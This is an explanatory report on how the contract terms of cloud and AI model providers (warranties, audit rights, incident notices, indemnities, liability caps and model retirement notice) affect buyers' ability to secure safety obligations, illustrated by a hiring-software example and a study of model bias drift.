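# Contract terms of cloud and AI model providers, and whether they block safety obligations

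## The AI supply chain and what buyers ask of their suppliers

Most companies that use artificial intelligence pay to send requests over the internet to models trained by a handful of developers. These general-purpose models can write, summarise, classify and program across almost any subject. The supplier usually writes the contract, which determines what the customer may do with the model, what the supplier promises about it, and who pays when something goes wrong.

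These terms matter for AI safety because much of what can go wrong depends on training, pre-release testing and later updates, which only the developer controls. A business that deploys the model sees only its outputs. It can try to make up for this by seeking a contract with a promise about how the model will behave, a right to check that it does, and a right to be told about failures. Reading contracts can largely show whether suppliers' terms stop buyers from getting these protections. It is harder to tell whether market concentration is the reason, because a supplier may refuse a clause for many reasons, and a buyer may lack one because it never asked.

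### A chain of separate contracts

The AI supply chain starts with data centres full of specialised chips, which are needed to train and run large models. Many businesses rent this computing capacity from a hyperscaler, one of the few companies that offer it at global scale, chiefly Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google. A model provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google develops a model and sells access to it, either directly or through a hyperscaler's platform. A downstream firm then builds a product on that model, often without the final user knowing which model it uses. One company can have two of these roles, as Google does by being both a hyperscaler and a model provider.

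Suppliers of AI products often depend on other suppliers. For example, a firm might sell software that ranks job applicants without having trained a model of its own. The software sends each application, with instructions on what to look for, to a model that the firm accesses through a hyperscaler, and turns the answer into a score. An employer subscribes to the software and interviews the top-ranked applicants. This arrangement involves at least three contracts: the employer's with the software firm, the firm's with the hyperscaler, and the hyperscaler's with the model provider. The firm may also have to accept the model provider's conditions of use.

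A contract generally binds only the parties who made it. Suppose the model begins to rank women lower after an update. The employer can complain to the software firm but has no contract with the company that updated the model. A rejected applicant has no contract with any of the suppliers.

*Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services*, written by Bridge, Costales and colleagues for the Intellectual Property Owners Association, a trade body, offers template clauses for companies that buy AI. The clauses require the vendor to name any outside model on which its product depends and to summarise the restrictions that the model's owner places on its use. The vendor must also summarise its own licence for that model, but only as far as the licence allows. Part of the upstream contract may therefore stay secret from the customers who depend on it, even under a draft that favours them. The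 same clause passes the model owner's restrictions down to the customer, but no promise from the owner about how the model behaves.

Law can make the missing information matter more. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) describes how European companies turn their duties under the European Union's AI Act into demands on suppliers, through questionnaires, warranties, audit clauses and incident-notification requirements. Recruitment systems may fall into the Act's high-risk class, and a business that rebrands or substantially modifies someone else's system may take on a provider's legal responsibilities. Our software firm could then have to supply evidence that only the model provider has. Okoro and Radeljić warn that a customer may not get complete information from a vendor because of intellectual property, security concerns or weak contractual rights. Their work is a desk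 study of law and documents, built around business scenarios in four African countries, so it doesn't measure how often this happens.

### Three things to ask for

The software firm might ask its upstream suppliers for a safety obligation, an audit right and an incident notice. The toolkit has a clause similar to each. Lawyers at Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Caterpillar and Capital One helped write the clauses as opening positions, with weaker fallbacks in case the supplier objects. The clauses are therefore decent evidence of what well-advised buyers think is worth requesting, but they don't show what suppliers agree to.

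A **safety obligation** is a duty on a supplier to test, limit, disclose or correct how its AI behaves. The clause closest to a safety obligation is a warranty against "material degradation", in which the supplier promises not to make any change that causes a material drop in an agreed service level or accuracy target. If the supplier proposes a change that is likely to cause such a drop, it must give written notice, and the customer may stay on the old version or end the affected part of the contract without penalty. A related clause lets the customer keep one version of the model for twelve months from its general release, after which the supplier can retire it on ninety days' notice.

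Bridge and colleagues list hiring among the high-stakes uses that call for specific numbers and remedies in the contract. For the hiring software, the parties could agree on a set of test applications and require that the model's scores for equally qualified men and women differ by no more than a stated margin, and that no update widen the gap. The buyer would have to write that clause itself. The toolkit's warranties list "Safety" among the agreed service levels, but the exhibit meant to hold the measurable targets has headings for availability, speed, capacity, accuracy, fabricated claims and refusals, and none for safety. The refusal target may even work against safety, since it caps how often the model may decline a permitted request and so protects customers from a supplier that tightens its content filters too far.

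Bridge and colleagues expect suppliers to object that a model's outputs are probabilistic, that the parties may disagree over measurement, and that accuracy depends on the customer's inputs. The last objection is strong in the hiring case, because the software firm writes the instructions and may itself have caused a skewed ranking. Bridge and colleagues reply that the commitments should be statistical, cover only named tasks, and use a measurement method fixed in advance. They discuss the subject under the heading "Possible Future Issues", which suggests that they do not regard such warranties as settled practice.

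An **audit right** lets a buyer inspect a supplier or send an independent party to do so. The model clause allows one audit a year, plus extra ones when the buyer's regulator requires them or after a security incident. The buyer or its auditor gets the information reasonably necessary to verify compliance, interviews with staff, and copies of recent security reports. These include the SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor assesses how a company's controls worked over several months.

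The audit clause lets the auditor verify compliance with the contract's security section, but not with the accuracy warranties. An auditor sent by the hiring-software firm could therefore ask who has access to applicants' data, but would have no clear right to ask how the model provider tested for bias. A buyer who cares about the model's behaviour needs to widen the clause before negotiations start.

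An **incident notice** is a duty to tell a customer, within a set time, that something has gone wrong. The toolkit gives the supplier 24 hours from discovering an incident, and a suspected incident counts. The fallback is 72 hours from when the supplier confirms the incident. The later starting point may delay the notice more than the extra two days do, because the supplier decides how long confirmation takes.

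The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. Bridge and colleagues have in mind attacks and leaks: prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model), theft of the model, and one customer's data appearing in another's results. Under this definition, if a model started marking down job applicants with career gaps, the model provider could know of the fault and correct it without owing the software firm an incident notice, because there was no attack or leak. The firm would need a broader trigger for notice, such as any fault the provider finds in how the model treats different groups of people.

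### How concentrated the suppliers are

AWS, Microsoft and Google together took 61% of the $168 billion that companies worldwide spent on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Their combined share was 63% a year earlier, according to Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Concentration at this link of the supply chain is high but fell slightly over the year, while the market grew by 55%.

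Spending on models is more lopsided. The estimates below cover access through an API, the interface by which one program calls another. They come from Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, published on 3 November 2026. Menlo is a venture capital firm and an investor in Anthropic, which it ranks first.

| Market | Company | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure spending, third quarter (Haranas) | AWS | 29% | 26% |
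| | Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
| | Google | 13% | 16% |
| Business spending on model APIs (Menlo Ventures) | Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| | OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| | Google | 21% | 9% |

The ranking of the model providers is not very reliable. *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, which reports an earlier survey by another venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, puts OpenAI's share of large companies' spending at about 56%. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI. The 100 chief information officers it surveyed, all at Forbes Global 2000 companies, expected OpenAI to have 53% in 2026 and Anthropic and Google to have 18% each, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. This survey and Menlo's disagree about who leads, but they give similar figures for the three companies' combined share of spending,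 which is 95% in Menlo's estimate and 89% in the officers' forecast.

Providers' relative positions change again if we count customers instead of dollars. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 68% of the organisations surveyed in September used Google in production and 41% used OpenAI, though the Google figure combines its cloud and its models.

Payment records, which avoid the weaknesses of surveys, show that many AI buyers already have a second supplier. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses the transactions of US businesses that are customers of the payments company Ramp. In October 2026, 56.8% of them paid for AI, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. At least 28.6% must therefore have paid both companies, which is about half of the businesses that paid for AI. However, Ramp's customers are not a random sample, and *AI adoption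 in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains that a payment can be for any AI product or service, so some of the businesses that paid both companies may have only two chatbot subscriptions.

Some customers have more influence over a model provider than others. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses bring in 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers, and that the median firm spends $16.32 per employee per month. A model provider has reason to listen to a customer in that top 1%, while a small hiring-software firm is more likely to have to accept the published contract.

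### What open-weight models change

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and run a copy. Menlo Ventures puts these open models at 19% of business use but only 4% of spending. Their lower prices explain the gap. *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), a Chinese news account of the Menlo report from 观察者网, gives an average price per million tokens (the fragments of text that suppliers use to measure usage) of $0.13 for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, 19% of the tokens would make up about 4% of the bill.

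With its own copy of the model, the hiring-software firm doesn't need anyone's promise not to change it. The firm can keep the same version for as long as it likes, test it however it chooses, and move it to another cloud company. But nobody upstream owes the firm much. A developer who gives a model away typically offers no warranty, and often doesn't know who is running it and so cannot warn them of a fault. The safety work falls to the firm, and few firms seem ready for it. 观察者网 reports that only 10% of AI developers gave models further training in 2026, and that 91% of those relied on outside partners. VentureBeat found that 27% of responding organisations could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight.

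Buyers whose own customers rule out Chinese models also have much less choice among open models. Chinese models account for 89% of US companies' spending on open models, and Meta's Llama, the most used Western one, accounts for 7%.

### Contracts of adhesion and the test for a chokepoint

A contract of adhesion is written by one side, and the other can only accept or refuse it. Standard terms, the published contract that a supplier offers to every customer who has not negotiated another, often work this way, although a large bank can sometimes negotiate changes to terms that a start-up must accept or refuse. Suppliers can have a legitimate reason to use such contracts, since a company with hundreds of thousands of customers cannot bargain with each of them. The legal scholar Friedrich Kessler, whose 1943 article *Contracts of Adhesion* shaped the American debate, saw the problem as the weaker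 party's inability to shop around for better terms, either because the supplier has a monopoly or because all its competitors use the same clauses.

Because of Kessler's second cause, market shares alone cannot show that contracts block safety. If every supplier refuses audits, a buyer cannot get them, whether the market has one supplier or thirty. In a market of three, one supplier that agrees to audits is enough. A link in the chain is a chokepoint for a particular term when all three conditions hold: buyers want the term, suppliers refuse it, and no other supplier or route provides it.

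Buyer demand for a contract term is hard to document. A clause in a toolkit shows that some lawyers would like the term. Evidence that buyers asked for it, paid extra for it or walked away from deals that lacked it would be much stronger.

A supplier's refusal can also be partial. Bridge and colleagues expect suppliers to offer "commercially reasonable efforts" instead of specific duties, summary reports instead of audits, and notice "without undue delay" instead of a deadline in hours. Whether such a counter-offer amounts to a refusal depends on what the buyer wanted. A security report may satisfy a firm that worries about stolen data, but the hiring-software firm can't learn from it how the model ranks applicants.

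Whether a buyer has another way to get what it wants from a supplier can depend on the request. The hiring-software firm could send the model a thousand pairs of applications, identical except for the applicant's name, and repeat the test after every update. This would give it much of what it wanted from an audit, without anyone's agreement. It has no similar substitute for an incident notice. If another customer reports a fault to the model provider, the software firm can learn of it only from someone who already knows, unless its own tests happen to catch the same fault.

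## What the standard contracts say about safety, audits and incidents

A business can start using a model through an API without speaking to anyone at the company that made it. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bind a customer as soon as it accepts them online or first uses the service. The AWS Customer Agreement, last revised on 1 June 2026, takes effect in the same way (AWS, 2026). These published terms show what a buyer gets without bargaining, but negotiated contracts are rarely public.

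The current version of OpenAI's business contract, the Services Agreement, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. The clauses ConductAtlas quotes, on subjects such as the ownership of outputs and excluded damages, closely match the May 2025 version, so that version is a reasonable but not certain guide to the rest of the current one.

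A customer that buys through a hyperscaler may have to accept two sets of terms. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists the conditions for outside models on Bedrock, AWS's platform for models from many developers. Anthropic sells its Claude models there itself, so the hiring-software firm would have one contract with AWS for the platform and another with Anthropic for the model, which would give it a direct claim on Anthropic. AWS itself sells Alibaba's Qwen models, and customers accept the open licences under which Alibaba published them. AWS classes Qwen as third-party content and gives no warranty for it.

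Software companies can pass the same terms on to their own customers. Hyland's *Additional AI Terms* (2026) make any model the company supplies through Bedrock subject to both AWS's terms and the model maker's.

### Warranties and responsibility for outputs

A warranty is a promise about a product that gives the buyer a claim if the promise is false. Anthropic warrants only that it has the authority to make the contract and that doing so breaks none of its corporate rules. It supplies the model "as is" and declines to promise that outputs will be accurate, complete or error-free. AWS likewise gives no warranty for its services, its own content or other companies' content.

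OpenAI offers slightly more. In its May 2025 agreement, it warranted that its services would "conform in all material respects with the Documentation". How much this protects a buyer depends on what OpenAI writes in the documentation. A customer would have a claim if the documentation stated a maximum input length and the model kept rejecting shorter inputs. The hiring-software firm would have no claim over a skewed ranking unless the documentation described how the model treats men and women. OpenAI also declined to promise that it would correct defects.

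Both model providers make the customer responsible for how it uses a model's outputs. Anthropic's customers must judge whether an output suits their purpose and whether a person should review it, and they must warn their own users that factual statements may be false. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement makes the customer "solely responsible" for using and evaluating outputs. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, apply a similar rule to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as sending messages or making purchases. The customer decides what access and authority an agent gets, must supervise it, and is responsible for its actions.

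Part of this rule is reasonable, because a provider that sells the same model to recipe sites and recruiters cannot check every use. The rule is harder to defend when the provider's own update causes the fault, because the firm must then detect and bear the effects of a decision it had no part in.

One clause in Anthropic's terms could support a safety claim. It requires each party to comply with the laws that apply to its own role, which for Anthropic is providing the service. If a law required model providers to test for certain dangers and Anthropic failed to do so, a customer could argue that Anthropic had also broken the contract. The protection this gives depends on what legislators require.

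Voluntary commitments probably have less force between provider and customer. Anthropic's list of the documents that make up the contract includes its usage policy, data-processing terms and price page, but not its published safety policies. A customer who chose Anthropic because of those policies would struggle to enforce them.

### Who has to inform whom

The suppliers' contracts include duties to share information, but the customer bears most of those related to safety. The table lists the main duties, excluding those in the separate agreements on personal data. It covers Anthropic's current terms, OpenAI's May 2025 terms, and AWS's Customer Agreement with the August 2025 Service Terms that AWS (2025) adds to it.

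| Supplier | What the customer owes the supplier | What the supplier owes the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Answers to reasonable requests about its identity and its use of the model; prompt notice of a compromised or attacked account | Reasonable efforts to give notice of a suspension |
| OpenAI | Prompt notice of unauthorised access to its account or the service | A copy of the latest security audit report, on request, at most once a year; notice of an update that materially reduces functionality; reasonable efforts to give notice of a suspension |
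| AWS | Help in tracing the source of problems | Notice of government orders for the customer's data, where lawful; notice before it withdraws an important function |

The customer's duties can also serve safety. A model provider that suspects someone of using its model to plan cyberattacks needs to find out who the customer is and what it is doing, and Anthropic's right to ask helps with that. Usage rules serve safety too. AWS's Responsible AI Policy (2025) forbids customers to use any model on its platform, including other companies' models, for deliberate disinformation, unlawful tracking or impersonation without consent. The suppliers write these safety obligations for their customers, and the contracts cover misuse by customers but contain very little about faults in the model itself.

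A customer has no matching right to question the supplier. The hiring-software firm must explain its use of Claude if Anthropic reasonably asks, but cannot require Anthropic to explain how it tested Claude for bias.

#### Audits

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's audit clause lets the customer request the latest report by an independent auditor but gives no right of inspection. The report assesses the design and effectiveness of OpenAI's security policies, procedures and controls. The measures OpenAI promises to maintain cover matters such as encryption, access to customer data and logs of that access, so the report deals with security, not with how the model ranks applicants.

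The report is also confidential. OpenAI lets the customer share it only with employees, contractors, affiliates and agents who need to know its contents and accept similar duties of confidentiality. An employer that subscribes to the hiring software isn't in any of these groups, so if it asked for proof that the underlying model was secure, the software firm would need OpenAI's permission before handing over the report.

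Neither Anthropic's Commercial Terms nor AWS's Customer Agreement contains a general audit right. Separate data-processing agreements can add a narrow one. For example, OpenAI (2025) allows at most one audit a year of how it handles personal data, at the customer's expense.

A customer can still test the model from outside. Sending it paired job applications is ordinary use of the service, and no clause in these contracts forbids it. Adversarial testing is riskier, because the tester tries to make the model break its rules. In May 2025 OpenAI prohibited customers from bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations", with no stated exception for research or quality control. A firm that tested whether an applicant could trick the model into giving a top score might therefore break the contract. OpenAI could then suspend the firm's access, and the firm would lose its protection against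 claims for indirect losses.

#### Incidents

The incident duties cover security. Customers of both model providers must report intrusions into their accounts, and OpenAI must promptly tell business customers about breaches of personal data, according to ConductAtlas. In the main contracts, none of the three suppliers promises to report faults in a model's behaviour, whether the supplier found them or another customer complained of them, or to announce changes in behaviour after an update.

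OpenAI's duty to announce reduced functionality comes closest. It would probably apply if an update removed a model's ability to read images. But if the updated model still scored every application and began to mark women down, OpenAI could argue that the service had lost no function and that it owed the hiring-software firm no notice. The firm would answer that fair scoring is part of the function, but nothing in the clause establishes that.

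Buyers can try to fill such gaps with the questionnaires that Okoro and Radeljić describe, but under the AWS agreement, neither side is bound by additional terms related to a response to a questionnaire or a request for proposals. A customer could therefore receive a reassuring answer about safety testing without AWS being contractually obliged to do the testing. The customer would have to get the answer written into the contract to make it binding.

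### What OpenAI asks of its own suppliers

OpenAI asks for much more from its suppliers than it gives its customers. Its *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) require companies that provide OpenAI with goods, services or software to report an actual or suspected security incident within 48 hours of becoming aware of it. Suppliers must also give advance notice of any material change to their systems that could reasonably affect the security of OpenAI's data. During the contract and for a year afterwards, OpenAI or its auditor may review a supplier's relevant books, records and facilities.

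OpenAI also uses a flow-down clause, which requires a supplier to impose the same duties on its own suppliers. Each third party in the supplier's risk programme must accept safeguards at least as strict as OpenAI's, and the supplier must name its critical sub-suppliers on request. The hiring-software firm would want similar terms from OpenAI.

Some of the difference has a practical explanation. OpenAI can inspect the suppliers that handle its data, but it could not receive inspectors from every business that uses its API, and the visits could create security risks. This argument is much weaker for notices, because a provider that discovers a serious fault in a model can easily email every affected customer. It may have other reasons to stay silent, such as the fear that customers will use the notice against it in a lawsuit.

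Even as a buyer, however, OpenAI limits its demands to the security and availability of data and services. It defines an incident as unauthorised access, use, disclosure, alteration or destruction of its data, or disruption to the data's availability. An AI tool that began to give biased answers would fall outside this definition. Many of OpenAI's suppliers presumably sell it no AI, so it has less reason to ask about model behaviour. Still, OpenAI has plenty of bargaining power and has not written the clause that a safety-minded customer would need. Weak bargaining power may be only part of the reason such clauses are missing, since the security terms normally used in contracts do not cover model behaviour.

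The document shows what OpenAI asks for at the start. A hyperscaler that rents computing capacity to OpenAI may well have negotiated something else.

### Indemnities

An indemnity is a promise to cover the cost of claims that outsiders bring against the other party. Anthropic, OpenAI and AWS all indemnify business customers against certain intellectual property claims. Anthropic covers claims over a customer's paid use of the service, its outputs, and the data Anthropic trained the model on. OpenAI covers the outputs of its API and of ChatGPT's enterprise versions. AWS defends customers against claims that its services infringe. It also covers the output of certain AI services, and added three to the list in August 2026, according to ConductAtlas.

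These promises are an improvement for customers. In early 2023, the published terms of ChatGPT and several of its rivals left the risk of copyright claims with the user. Suppliers have since accepted part of that risk for their business customers, so they could later accept other terms that they refuse in their standard contracts today.

Each indemnity has exceptions. Anthropic does not pay to the extent that a claim arises from combining its service or outputs with someone else's technology, and almost every downstream product is such a combination. AWS excludes claims over infringing material that the customer supplied, according to ConductAtlas. OpenAI withdraws its protection for outputs if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" its relevant citation, filtering or safety features. This exception gives customers a financial reason to keep safety features on, but only because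 they might face an intellectual property claim.

None of the three offers a similar indemnity for discrimination, defamation or physical injury. For these claims the promise may run the other way. Suppose that a rejected applicant sued the model provider over a biased ranking:

- Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, the hiring-software firm had to cover claims related to its own application. It would probably have to pay, even if an update by OpenAI had caused the bias.
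- AWS asks its customers to cover any third-party claim that concerns their use of its services, as far as the law permits. The firm's position would be much the same if the applicant sued AWS.
- Anthropic asks for less. Its customers cover claims related to the data they submit or to uses that break its rules, and they owe nothing to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of law or breach of contract.

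OpenAI's clause also puts much of the legal risk of outputs on the customer who owns them. It assigns the customer whatever rights OpenAI has in the outputs, which most businesses want. But it treats both inputs and outputs as the customer's content, and the customer must cover claims related to that content, except for intellectual property claims that OpenAI has agreed to cover.

Even the narrower Anthropic clause could lead to a dispute. The software firm submits job applications as data, so Anthropic might argue that a claim about how the applications were ranked is related to that data. The firm would reply that the claim is about the model. In many legal systems, a court that cannot resolve an ambiguity may read the clause against the party that wrote it. Anthropic's customers agree that neither party counts as the drafter, so they may lose that protection even though they had no say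 in the wording.

### Liability caps

A liability cap sets the most that one party must pay the other under the contract. Anthropic sets it at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and OpenAI used almost the same formula in May 2025. AWS counts only the fees for the services that gave rise to the liability. A customer who spends heavily on storage and lightly on AI would therefore have a low cap for an AI failure.

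All three caps are mutual, so if a small customer breaks the contract and causes the supplier a large loss, the cap normally limits what the customer owes. This is valuable to a start-up that could not survive a large claim, and many AI vendors do not offer it.

The suppliers also exclude some kinds of loss altogether. Anthropic's list includes lost profits, revenue, contracts and goodwill. If employers cancelled their subscriptions because the hiring software had become biased, the firm's main loss would be the subscription revenue, and it could not recover that from Anthropic even if the amount was below the cap.

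The exceptions show which failures the suppliers take most seriously. In May 2025 OpenAI lifted its liability cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. It also accepted liability for indirect losses if it failed to maintain its promised security measures, although the cap still applied to the total. It made no exception for a model that behaved unsafely, so a customer whose data leaked because of weak security could claim for a wider range of losses than one whose model gave harmful answers.

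A mutual liability cap can also favor the provider. AWS's cap exempts payments under its indemnity section, which makes AWS cover claims that its services infringe intellectual property but makes the customer cover any third-party claim concerning its use of the services. The customer's liability for those claims is therefore uncapped, while AWS's liability for failures other than infringement stays capped. Anthropic also exempts indemnities, but its customers have to cover a narrower set of claims.

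### How typical these terms are

*The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) gives the broadest picture of published terms. The two law professors started from a venture capital firm's ranking of the most visited AI websites and a law firm's list of products that interested its clients, and ended with a sample of 86 generative AI tools. Research assistants collected the terms between January and May 2025, and at least two of them reviewed each set.

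Of these, 97.7% exclude or limit warranties and 84.9% have a clause meant to defeat negligence claims. Negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, is one of the main grounds on which someone harmed by a faulty product might sue. Newman and Sawicki include several kinds of wording in this category, from statements that people use a tool at their own risk to denials of all liability, and they say it is unclear whether courts would enforce the broadest versions. The business terms are milder. Anthropic's contract caps its liability for negligence at twelve months' fees rather than excluding it entirely.

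The differences are larger for financial liability. In the survey, 83.7% of tools limit or fix the damages that a user can recover, and some set the limit as low as $50. Users of 75 of the 86 tools must indemnify the provider. Only two tools, Adobe Firefly and SummarizeBot, promise to cover users against copyright claims over outputs. Newman and Sawicki put US statutory damages for such claims at up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully infringes. OpenAI restricts its indemnity to business products, so its ordinary users aren't covered.

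Just over half of the tools in the survey require arbitration, a private alternative to court, compared with about two-thirds in an earlier survey of online terms in other industries. Anthropic and OpenAI both require it of their business customers. Newman and Sawicki argue that settling disputes privately deprives courts and legislators of cases from which the law could develop. It could also deprive buyers of information, because a public lawsuit over a faulty model is one of the few ways other customers could learn of the fault without the provider's help.

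These figures describe terms published online. Newman and Sawicki left out the cloud AI products of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and several enterprise tools that rely heavily on private contracts. They looked for clauses on copyright, disputes and changes to the terms, so they did not count audit rights, incident notices or duties to test a model. The survey is good evidence that one-sided terms are normal for small users, but it provides no evidence about what a bank can obtain in a negotiated contract.

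Figures on business contracts come from TermScout, which rates and certifies technology contracts. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* compares TermScout's data on AI vendors with its data on subscription software. The table shows these averages beside the three suppliers' terms, with OpenAI's taken from its May 2025 agreement.

| Clause | AI vendors | Subscription software | Anthropic | OpenAI | AWS |
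|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% | No | Yes | No |
| Covers customers against intellectual property claims | 33% | Not given | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Mack doesn't name the vendors or say how many AI contracts were in the sample, and TermScout has a commercial interest in showing that buyers need help with contracts, so the percentages are best read as rough estimates. They suggest that AI vendors promise less about performance than other software companies, perhaps because a model's output is harder to predict.

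The largest suppliers also appear to be more generous than the average AI vendor on mutual caps and intellectual property. This may be evidence against market concentration as the main cause of harsh terms, but it doesn't rule out market power, because a large company can afford to cover lawsuits that would bankrupt a start-up. A buyer who left Anthropic or OpenAI for a smaller vendor could easily end up with a worse contract.

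## The supplier's right to change the model, the terms or the service

Suppose the hiring-software firm works around the gaps in its contracts. It picks a model, pays an independent auditor to compare how the model ranks men and women, and shows employers the good result. The supplier still has three powers that could undo this work. It can alter or replace the model, so that the audit no longer describes the model that ranks applicants. It can amend the contract and remove terms the firm relied on. It can suspend access, which may force the firm to switch overnight to a model it has never tested.

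Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to commission an independent bias audit of the AI tools they use in hiring, and the result counts as evidence for up to a year. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested whether commercial language models stay the same for that long.

### How models changed over thirteen months

Facchini distinguishes two kinds of change. In version drift, the provider keeps the model but runs it differently, for example by adding a safety filter or changing a default setting. In product drift, the provider retires the model or offers a different one under the same name.

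The test involved venture capital rather than hiring. Each request asked a model to act as an investor, read a short pitch for a start-up, and decide whether to invest and how much. Each comparison kept the pitch the same and varied the founder's name, gender and university. The names signalled six origins, including White American, French and Roma. Half of the universities were elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and the rest had much weaker reputations. Facchini repeated every combination 25 times, so each test of a model took 5,400 requests.

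The first round, in September 2025, covered one model each from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral. The second, a year later, covered six models, including one from Anthropic. The third, in October 2026, added five more pitches, bringing the total to 248,400 requests.

By the second round, three of the four original models were no longer available. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek's from the service that Facchini used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its old name, which included a date and so was supposed to refer to a fixed version.

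GPT-4.1's results changed between 2025 and 2026. The average extra amount it offered founders from elite universities, compared with other founders, fell from €16,950 to €12,966. A preference of 0.30 standard deviations for French over White American names disappeared. Together, the nine effects Facchini measured changed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005).

The evidence that the model's behavior changed overall is stronger than the evidence for any particular change. The shifts in the elite and French effects were statistically significant when Facchini counted every request as a separate observation, but not under a stricter test of whether they would hold for other names. A repeat test five weeks later gives some idea of the model's ordinary variation. The elite advantage had barely moved, so its fall over the year was probably more than noise. The gender effect moved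 about as much in those five weeks as it had in a year.

Facchini cannot say what caused the change. The prompts were identical in both years, but the 2025 records do not show which model OpenAI's system reported using, so OpenAI may have changed how it served GPT-4.1 or replaced it with another model. In either case, the hiring-software firm's audit would be out of date.

#### Successor models

All four successors differed from the models they replaced, and the change in DeepSeek's could mislead an auditor. The old DeepSeek model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and the new one 33 points more often. But among founders who received money, the elite advantage fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would wrongly conclude that the new model was fairer. An auditor of a hiring model would make the same mistake by comparing the scores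 of shortlisted applicants and ignoring who made the shortlist.

The new DeepSeek model also favoured women more, by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the old model's 0.19. If the hiring-software firm had promised employers a maximum gap between men and women, the change of model might have pushed the gap over that limit.

For three of the four companies, Facchini compared a 2025 test of the old model with a 2026 test of the new one, so the results mix the effect of the replacement with any other changes during the year. For the fourth, OpenAI, Facchini tested both models on the same day, and their overall patterns clearly differed. The newer model's elite advantage was €24,987, almost twice the older model's, but the difference between the two was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

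The direction of the bias was much more stable than its size. Elite founders did better in all sixteen tests that used the original pitch, and their advantage was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch in the third round. Facchini therefore proposes auditing a provider's successive models as a class. Such an audit would tell the hiring-software firm which biases to look for, but could not show that a particular model stays within a fixed margin.

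#### How far the results reach

The elite advantage of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 nearly doubled between September and October 2026, from about €37,000 to about €71,000, although neither the model's name nor Facchini's settings changed. Anthropic may have changed something, or the model's results may vary a lot between runs. Facchini repeated each test only once and cannot tell which. If the results normally vary this much, a single audit would be weak evidence even on the day it was done, and better notice of changes from the supplier would not fix that.

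The study also used only one task, and nobody checked whether people associate the 36 names with the intended origins. Facchini developed the theory after seeing the first two rounds of data. An elite degree isn't a legally protected characteristic, and an investor might have a sound reason to value one. The study therefore doesn't show that hiring tools become unlawful within a year, but it gives reason to doubt that a year-old audit still describes a rented model.

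### How much notice customers get

Facchini also classified 43 passages from the public documents of the five providers and Together AI. No contract required the company to keep a particular model unchanged or to announce changes to it. The documentation did set notice periods for retiring models, ranging from none to six months. One person classified the passages, with help from a language model. Negotiated contracts may have different terms.

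The table lists the promises for generally available models. The Anthropic example comes from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, and the rest comes from Facchini.

| Company | Promised notice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1: 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | DeepSeek-V3.1: only the removal date is known |
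| Google | None | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 3.5 months |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason for the shorter notice on GPT-4.1. These were the only two cases in which Facchini could compare promised notice with actual notice, so they don't show that suppliers usually break such promises. On OpenAI's list of upcoming retirements, some models, such as GPT-5 and o3, got the full six months, while GPT-4o and two smaller models got three, as GPT-4.1 did.

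A supplier can also change how much notice it promises before retiring a model. An earlier copy of OpenAI's *Deprecations* page set a minimum of three months for specialised variants of its main models. The current page also puts image-generation models in that class. OpenAI gave customers about six months to leave one image model in June 2026, and three months to leave a newer one in November.

Anthropic's notice period is short, but it also publishes the earliest date on which it might retire each model. It released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and doesn't expect to retire it before 1 September 2027. This matches the twelve months of access to one version called for in the buyers' toolkit, although the date is tentative and isn't part of the contract. The time remaining also shrinks after release, so a firm that audited Fable 5.1 in summer 2027 might have to audit a new model within months.

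Customers can miss a redirect more easily than a retirement, because requests to a retired model fail. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026, and from 8 October it sent requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It disclosed the switch in a changelog but not in the model's responses. The customer's software kept working, but an audit of the original model would have gone out of date within eight weeks of the model's release.

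Customers who buy a model through a hyperscaler have another retirement schedule to track. AWS sets its own retirement dates for the Claude models on Bedrock, and Anthropic warns cloud customers not to rely on its notification emails. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page said that Anthropic notified customers with active deployments, but it did not include that warning. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, reserves the right to adjust its notice periods to fit those of providers such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

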